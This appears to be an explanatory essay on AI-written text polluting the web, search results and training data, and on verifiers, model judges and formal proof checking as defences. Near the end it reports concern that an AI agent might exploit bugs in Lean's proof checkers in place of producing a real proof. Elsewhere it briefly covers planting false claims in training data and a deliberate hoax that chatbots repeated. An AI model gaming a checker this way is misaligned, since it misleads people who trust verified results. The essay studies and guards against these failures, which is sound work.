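A page that nobody links to can still enter a training set, but few people will read it. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other important sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central group, which includes small-business and personal sites. The share was about 6% on .edu and .gov sites and 29.5% on .com sites.

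AI-written pages also reach readers through search engines. He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions in 2025. Of the sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6% were mostly AI-written, and at least one such site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the questions. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others. Graphite found that AI had written 14% of the top-ranking pages in Google, according to eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*.

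Chatbots that search the web also cite AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran a detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect. It flagged about 16% of them as AI-written. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The detector flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages that the chatbots cited, the true share would be about 23%.

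None of these figures is an error rate, since AI-written pages can be accurate and many human-written pages are wrong. Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from their monthly samples and found no sign that months with more AI text had more false claims. However, fifty people each checked claims from five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month, and could only have detected a very large change.

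The same study found that AI-written sites were more similar to each other in meaning than other sites were. In an extreme example from He and Govindan, 18 sites with a single advertising account had published over 290,000 posts, and each site credited all its articles to one invented author. If the model behind such a network has a fact wrong, the error can appear on many pages that look independent. For a model trained on those pages, these repeated errors are much closer to a coherent error than to scattered mistakes.

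### Three errors with a paper trail

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory method but means nothing. A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper and reported it on an online forum in November 2022. By early 2025, nearly two dozen articles had used it, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who searches for fraudulent papers, suggested that a program had misread a two-column article from 1959 by joining words from neighboring columns. The AI Incident Database lists a mistranslation from Farsi in papers from 2017 and 2019 as a probable second cause. Most of the articles Magazinov found had authors from Iran, which is consistent with that explanation (Retraction Watch, 2025).

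Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call "vegetative electron microscopy" a "digital fossil". They tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from two 1950s papers and checking whether they continued with it. GPT-3, from 2020, did so and older models did not, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*.

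We have direct evidence that the phrase was in print before GPT-3 existed and that GPT-3 could reproduce it. The misread-column explanation is a guess, and Common Crawl is only the likely route into the training data. The claim that models then passed the phrase into new papers is also an inference. Some recent authors may have got it from a chatbot, but the same mistranslation would explain their papers just as well.

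The second error was planted deliberately by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, who in early 2024 invented "bixonimania", a skin condition around the eyes supposedly caused by looking at screens. Smithsonian Magazine reports that her team published two blog posts and two fake studies on a preprint server, where papers appear before peer review. In the studies, the team thanked "Starfleet Academy" and stated that the research was made up. On 13 April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania a "rare condition", according to Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*, and Futurism reports that Gemini and ChatGPT described it as real within weeks of the fake studies appearing. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints in a paper in the journal *Cureus*,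 which later retracted it.

The publications, the chatbots' answers and the citation are all on record, but there is no record of how the chatbots came across the disease. They most likely found it through live search, because their answers came so soon after the publications, whereas a new pretraining run takes months to reach users. It's also unclear whether the *Cureus* authors found the preprints through a chatbot or an ordinary search.

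Invented references are much more common than either of these. Naddaf and Quill, in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, report a *Nature* analysis suggesting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid AI-generated references. In one case, a dental journal cited a paper under the name of Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, who didn't recognize it. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a review that found fabricated references in 2,564 papers, with a steep rise in 2024. The rate was still low, at 16.7 per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers.

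A fake reference can start to look real once several papers have used it. According to Information Matters, Google Scholar lists even works found only in other papers' references, so searching for the title brings up an entry that seems to confirm it. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations and notes that such references existed before language models. The repetition is well documented, but its cause usually isn't. A later author may have copied the reference from an earlier paper, or a model may have produced the same plausible title independently. Neither would show that a model had learned the reference from a paper that cites it.

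### Live search and training

When a chatbot searches the web, software adds the text of pages that match the question to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) call this retrieval-augmented generation in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*. The model's parameters don't change, so a false page can affect answers as soon as the search engine lists it, and the effect ends when the page disappears from the results. A single page may be enough if no other page covers the subject. Users can also see the page if the chatbot links to it.

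Errors from training take longer to appear than errors from search, and they are harder to remove. A page has to be in the crawl, pass the developer's filters and turn up often enough for the model to learn from it. Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents to plant a false claim. But once the claim is in the parameters, deleting the pages doesn't remove it from the model, which can repeat it without giving a source that anyone could check. Asking the question with search turned off helps to show whether an error came from training or from search, as in the test with passages from the 1950s papers.

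If people post a chatbot's false answer about bixonimania, the next web crawl for training data may collect it, and the error could then outlast the fake studies, which are now offline. Press coverage of the hoax has probably put far more correct pages than false ones on the web, but most errors never get that kind of coverage.

### Search results that fill with AI text

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how a buildup of synthetic pages affects a search-based system. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, and collected ten web pages for each from Google. A language model rated 52% of these original pages as correct.

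They then had a small model, GPT-5-nano, write two kinds of synthetic page. For the optimized pages, it combined several of the originals into an article designed to rank well in search, as a content farm might, and 67% of these pages were correct. For the misleading pages, it wrote an attractive draft without the originals and then replaced facts with plausible false ones, and only 38% were correct. The researchers added one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds, until two thirds of the pages were synthetic. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for BM25, a widely used method that ranks pages by matching words, and the second is for ranking by a language model.

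| Synthetic share of all pages | Optimized pages in the top ten | Answers correct | Misleading pages in the top ten | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% / 45.1% | 69.5% / 70.2% | 14.0% / under 0.1% | 67.9% / 66.6% |
| 50% | 68.1% / 76.0% | 69.1% / 70.9% | 24.3% / under 0.1% | 66.8% / 69.0% |
| 67% | 81.0% / 80.0% | 67.7% / 70.2% | 19.0% / 0.1% | 65.6% / 67.9% |

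Both rankers favored the optimized pages, which made up a larger share of the top ten than of the whole collection. By the last round, the optimized pages supplied more than 80% of the citations in the answers. Accuracy hardly changed, and with 1,000 questions, most of the differences in accuracy are small enough to be chance. Someone who monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice that AI text had replaced most of the human sources.

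Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy". The optimized pages were correct more often than the originals, perhaps because each drew on several originals, so we should expect accuracy to stay stable. Yu and colleagues see the takeover by optimized pages as the first stage of a decline. In the second stage, low-quality or malicious pages also get into the search results. They meant the misleading pages to simulate this stage.

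Misleading pages did little harm relative to their number. When the language model ranked the pages, almost no misleading ones reached the top ten. BM25 put many there, but the model that wrote the answers cited them at most 0.5% of the time. It may have been able to answer many of the questions without the pages, or its answers may have been influenced by other pages that contradicted the misleading ones. Neither defense would work for an invented disease that only the hoaxer's own pages mention. The same small model wrote the synthetic pages, ranked them and answered the questions, so it may have favored optimized pages partly because they matched its own style.

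### Why large models haven't visibly deteriorated

The largest models are getting better at predicting text, and faster than before. They might be getting worse if AI text on the web were already doing serious damage. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives OpenAI's pretraining loss for several years of base models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the evaluation organization METR (2026) calculated from these data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

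This is strong evidence against the most dramatic prediction, a general breakdown of models that train on the contaminated web, but weak evidence about facts. The test text is OpenAI's own code, which has little to do with birthdays, drug doses or local history. Even on ordinary text, average loss would barely rise if a model got worse at rare facts. Suppose that one token in a thousand states a rare fact, and that a model's loss on those tokens doubles from 5 bits to 10. The probability it gives the right token falls from 1/32 to less than 1/1,000, but its average loss rises by only 0.005 bits, which a slight improvement on common words would hide.

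The record also can't show what would have happened with cleaner data. Better algorithms, more computing power and careful data selection may have outweighed the harm from AI text. If so, the loss would have fallen further without that text.

It may also be too early to see much of an effect. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text was on about 11% of pages in January 2025, less than half its share in August 2026. Developers also still have the older crawls. A more direct test would be to ask successive models the same obscure questions with search turned off, and check whether their wrong answers match errors that have spread on the web.

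## Checks from outside the model: filtering, verifiers and proof

Developers can check text from the web or from a model before they train on it. Every practical check lets some false text through and throws out some true text, and simple arithmetic shows how much these two error rates matter.

### What an imperfect verifier lets through

Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs are false, and that a verifier rejects 90% of the false ones and accepts 90% of the true ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 200 are false, and 20 of those get through along with 720 true ones. The false share of what the developer keeps is 20/740, or 2.7%. In general, if p is the false share before the check, φ is the share of true outputs that the verifier accepts, and ψ is the share of false outputs that it accepts, then

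false share after the check = pψ / (pψ + (1 − p)φ)

Now suppose the verifier has the same blind spots as the model and rejects only 30% of its false outputs. Then 140 false outputs get through with the 720 true ones, so 16% of the kept text is false. The same verifier might do well on other models' mistakes, so a test on a general collection of false claims could miss the problem.

The argument that verification can prevent model collapse goes back to *Beyond Model Collapse*, by Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024). They observed that a model may produce good answers without being able to pick them out. They trained a network on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, which a program can calculate exactly. With greedy decoding, 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the right values. When the network produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was right for 60.4%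 of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was right for only 19.2%. An outside check could therefore have tripled the share of matrices answered correctly.

Feng and colleagues also proved a result for a simple task with two possible labels. It depends on what they call the breakdown point:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a model trained on the accepted labels becomes perfectly accurate if the error rate p is below the breakdown point p*, and perfectly wrong if p is above it. At p*, exactly half of the accepted labels are false. The breakdown point is 90% for the first verifier above and 56% for the second, so with either one, an error rate of 20% would not stop the model from becoming perfectly accurate given unlimited data.

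That is too optimistic for facts. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that the theorem treats errors as independent noise in the labels, so correct labels on similar examples can outweigh the wrong ones. A made-up birthday has no similar examples to correct it. Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model isn't always a better verifier. Training on news summaries written by Llama 2 gave worse results when Llama 3 selected the summaries than when Llama 2 did.

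### Many rounds with the same verifier

Yi and colleagues studied what happens when a model repeatedly generates data, a verifier filters the data, and the model retrains on what is left. In their theory, the model estimates the coefficients of a straight-line relationship. The verifier has its own estimate, which may be somewhat wrong, and accepts only data that roughly fit it. Filtering makes the model's estimate less variable but pulls it toward the verifier's. After many rounds, the model's estimate converges to the verifier's, which the researchers call the verifier's "knowledge center". The verifier's strictness affects how fast the model converges but not the estimate it reaches.

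This explains why early gains can reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 9, and the verifier favors values around 10.5. Repeated retraining moves the estimate toward 10.5, so its error shrinks from 1 to 0 and then grows to 0.5. A developer who stopped after a few rounds would see only the improvement.

The improvement can still be large if the verifier knows much more than the model. In one of their experiments, an image generator first learned from only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on the full set of 60,000 images. Without the filter, its output became much worse. By analogy, a model trained this way on factual text should pick up both the verifier's knowledge and its mistakes. In the earlier calculation of how errors build up, the correction rate would be zero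 for every mistake the verifier shares with the model.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, assume a better verifier, which measures each answer's error exactly and accepts answers whose error is below a threshold. Because this verifier has no bias, repeated training keeps shrinking the model's initial error, provided that the threshold is strict enough, training updates all the parameters, and enough examples pass.

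Even so, a stricter threshold doesn't always help. It leaves fewer examples, and if the model's answers hardly vary, those that pass are mostly ones the model already got right. Some randomness in the answers can therefore improve the result. When training updates only some of the parameters, as many fine-tuning methods do to save compute, the error can fall and then rise as the threshold tightens. The analysis covers linear regression, so it can't show what threshold would suit a language model.

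### Which falsehoods each check can catch

Developers can choose among several kinds of check. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they can establish about a claim.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Falsehoods that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality filter | The text of a page | A score for how well written or typical it is | Fluent ones |
| Source label | Where the page came from | A tag, or a weight in training | Errors on reputable sites |
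| AI-text detector | The text, often with human text for comparison | An estimate of whether AI wrote it | Human errors, and AI errors it misses |
| Comparison with a document | A claim and a retrieved text | Supported, contradicted or not covered | Errors in the document |
| Model judge | A claim, sometimes with a source | A verdict | Errors that the judge shares |
| Human review | A claim and whatever the reviewer looks up | A verdict | Shared misconceptions, and errors outside the reviewer's expertise |
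| Running code | A program and its tests | Pass or fail | Faults that no test covers |
| Proof checking | A formal statement and its proof | Accept or reject | A formal statement that doesn't mean what readers think |

Developers routinely use filters of the first kind. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes perplexity filtering and the removal of duplicates as standard steps in preparing large corpora. A perplexity filter drops pages to which a reference model assigns too low a probability. This removes garbled text, but a popular misconception in ordinary prose is quite probable, and may be more probable than a true but surprising statement. Developers also use language models to filter pretraining text, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). For model-written text, Yi and colleagues list grammar checkers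 and model judges as common filters, and they cite the DeepSeek-Coder models as an example of developers generating data, checking it and retraining on what passes. PleIAs instead had its writing models work mainly from Wikipedia passages.

Source labels can help if a source's past record predicts its future accuracy, as in the experiments with random tags. But a label doesn't show whether an individual claim is true, and explicit warnings had little effect in the experiments with planted documents.

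### Detecting AI text is not detecting errors

SynthSentry is an AI-text detector that scores a whole collection of documents, so a developer can use it on a batch of text of unknown origin. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how often rare word sequences occur, and how much three small language models differ in their estimates of how predictable the text is. AI text tends to have fewer rare sequences and smaller differences between the three estimates. The score is how far these measurements are from those of human text written before AI text became common, adjusted for how much the measurements normally vary together.

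In tests on individual documents, the detector's AUC was between 0.81 and 0.97 for text from four small models, but each test had only 12 human and 12 AI documents. Repetitive human writing is a harder problem. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean collections, the detector flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical ones. A threshold based on a separate set of human text reduced this to 4.4%, although most of these test documents came from templates rather than real contracts or medical notes.

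Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious text helps a model learn facts. They mixed documents containing eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% AI text or repetitive filler, and fine-tuned a small model on it. Without filtering, the model recalled seven or eight of the facts, so filtering had little room to improve recall. When they removed the most suspicious 75% of the collection, recall dropped to five or six because the filter had started deleting documents that contained the facts.

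Even a perfect detector of AI text would show only whether a human or an AI wrote a text. If human and AI text in a corpus contain the same share of false claims, deleting all the AI text leaves that share unchanged. Deleting it could still help if many AI-written pages repeat one model's mistake, since those copies make the mistake look better supported than it is.

### Comparing a claim with a document

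Checking a text against a document is the first check in the table that concerns what the text claims. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much the document helps by giving the same model judges an answer with or without its source. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. Without the passages, the judge found no error in this careful-sounding answer in three attempts. Once it had them, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

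On a benchmark with labels for individual claims, the researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors a judge flags and the share of correct claims it leaves alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. Their scores were this close even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. If 20% of claims were false and a judge were equally good at flagging errors and leaving correct claims alone, removing the claims it flagged would reduce the false share to only about 16% without the source, but to about 6% with it.

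Given only the most relevant 11% of a source, the judges still found 98% of the errors they found with all of it. But they needed the right document. With a plausible but wrong one of the same length, the number of false complaints per correct answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9. Poor feedback can also make good text worse. In a test of following instructions, a model's answers at first met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met only 70%. When the model was told to revise without any comments, they met 87%.

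Searching the web can supply the missing document. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge model accepted the claim that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called it "a well-documented fact". With search results, it correctly named Johnny Depp. The answer and the first verdict came from two models from the Qwen3 family, so this may have been a shared error. Search still fails if it returns pages on another topic or too little evidence, and sometimes a judge misreads the evidence it has.

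A rewrite can also keep a claim but drop the reason to doubt it. *FACTWASH* (2026) examines notes in which AI software restated hearsay as fact. A person flagged 20 notes from a real system as misleading, and a model judge missed 14 of them. Its explanations often mentioned that the note had kept the core fact. A different prompt might have worked better, but any developer who has a model rewrite web pages as training text runs the same risk.

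The main weakness of checking a claim against a document is that the document may be wrong. The fake preprints about bixonimania would have supported every false statement about the disease, and search results can fill up with AI-written pages.

### A second model as judge

Without a document, a model judge has to rely on what it learned in training, so it matters how often different models make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give an exact formula. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

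p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

This shows how much a judge's accuracy helps when it checks a model with similar blind spots. In the table, each model accepts 10% of false claims overall. The last column uses the earlier example, in which 20% of outputs are false and the judge accepts 90% of true ones.

| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept | Judge's rejection rate on false claims the first model accepts | False share after the check |
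|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 2.7% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% | 8.5% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 21.7% |

In the bottom row the check makes the data slightly worse, because the judge passes every error and still rejects some true claims.

The middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured with truth probes on 15 open models. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Taking a judge from another developer hardly reduced shared errors. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs, and with another type of probe the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, mostly because some models are far more accurate than others, so a developer would usually gain more from an accurate judge than from an unrelated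 one. The models in this study judged fixed claims, and the researchers expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

Contradictions reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, checking for contradictions can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

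Adding judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation φ̄ between their errors, their effective number of independent votes is

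k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄)

With φ̄ = 0.391, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the majority vote. These questions are about how people read sentences, so the numbers may differ for questions of fact. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also shared errors with a different kind of automatic judge.

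Voting can't produce the right answer when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. That was more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so pairwise correlations can understate how often a large panel fails together. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a problem that every model fails may have a mistake in its answer key. The models may also have given different wrong answers, in which case their disagreement could have exposed some of these failures.

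That is less likely with multiple choice. In one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A judge that filters training data in the same way would remove correct answers to the questions it gets wrong, making it hard for the next model to surpass the judge.

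### Human review

People can look up records, telephone a witness or notice that a source is a joke. The bixonimania papers, for example, thanked Starfleet Academy, which might have alerted a reader. People's errors also seem less alike than those of models. By Kohli's measure, human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models, though the comparison favors people because their own majority defined the right answers. Reviewers can still share a misconception, and experts don't always check what they cite, as when a paper in *Cureus* cited bixonimania.

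The main limit on human review is volume. Kumar and colleagues point out that experts needed substantial effort to label a few thousand outputs for each collection in the study, and that a deployed system can write as many in seconds. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, but people can measure how well an automatic check works. If reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen claims that passed a verifier and find 27 false ones, the false share is about 2.7%, give or take one percentage point. A sample of that size would easily distinguish the good verifier in the first example from the one with shared blind spots.

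Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a model judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed if it is no more capable than the model it evaluates, whatever statistical correction is applied.

### Running code and checking proofs

Running a program tests its actual behavior instead of relying on an opinion about it. A fluent but wrong program fails if the tests cover what it is supposed to do. But in the experiments on teachers with planted errors, the query that requested two results instead of one would pass a test that only checked whether it ran.

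Mathematics has a stricter test, the formal proof, which spells out every step so that a computer can check it against the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the most popular software for this among mathematicians, and its shared library Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 years of work. AI now writes them much faster. Anthropic generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

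If a checker accepts no false proofs, ψ in the verifier formula is zero, so none of the accepted results are false even if 99% of a model's attempts fail. Failed attempts only waste computing time. This makes mathematics the strongest case for training a model on its own output.

But a checker can guarantee only that a proof establishes its formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No proof of it would pass, but a misstatement that happens to be true could pass and mislead readers. Someone also needs to check that the code matches the paper. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026,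 and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how far these checks can go. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

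1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged one set of these checks, in which all 175,187 modules compiled and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, but the checkers produced the verdicts, and other people could repeat the checks.

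Several checkers are necessary because a checker is also software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI helped people find a number of bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, and that some users worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hadn't seen an agent do this unless asked to, but responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

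### Facts without a checker

A theorem follows from definitions and axioms, so one file can contain everything a computer needs to check it. A birthday depends on an event outside the file, so software can only check the date against a document such as a register, which may be wrong. Many historical claims rest on a few surviving records that disagree. Evidence on whether a drug works comes from trials with limited samples, and later trials can change the conclusion. A statement about who holds an office can be true when a crawler collects it and false by the time the model is released. For claims like these, developers have to rely on documents, model judges and people, whose errors can overlap.

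In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. Their evidence is that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents, and it does not cover factual recall. One reason for such a gap may be that developers can generate and test mathematical answers in almost unlimited numbers but have no comparable way to test most claims about the world. A model's progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it has become more reliable about other kinds of facts.
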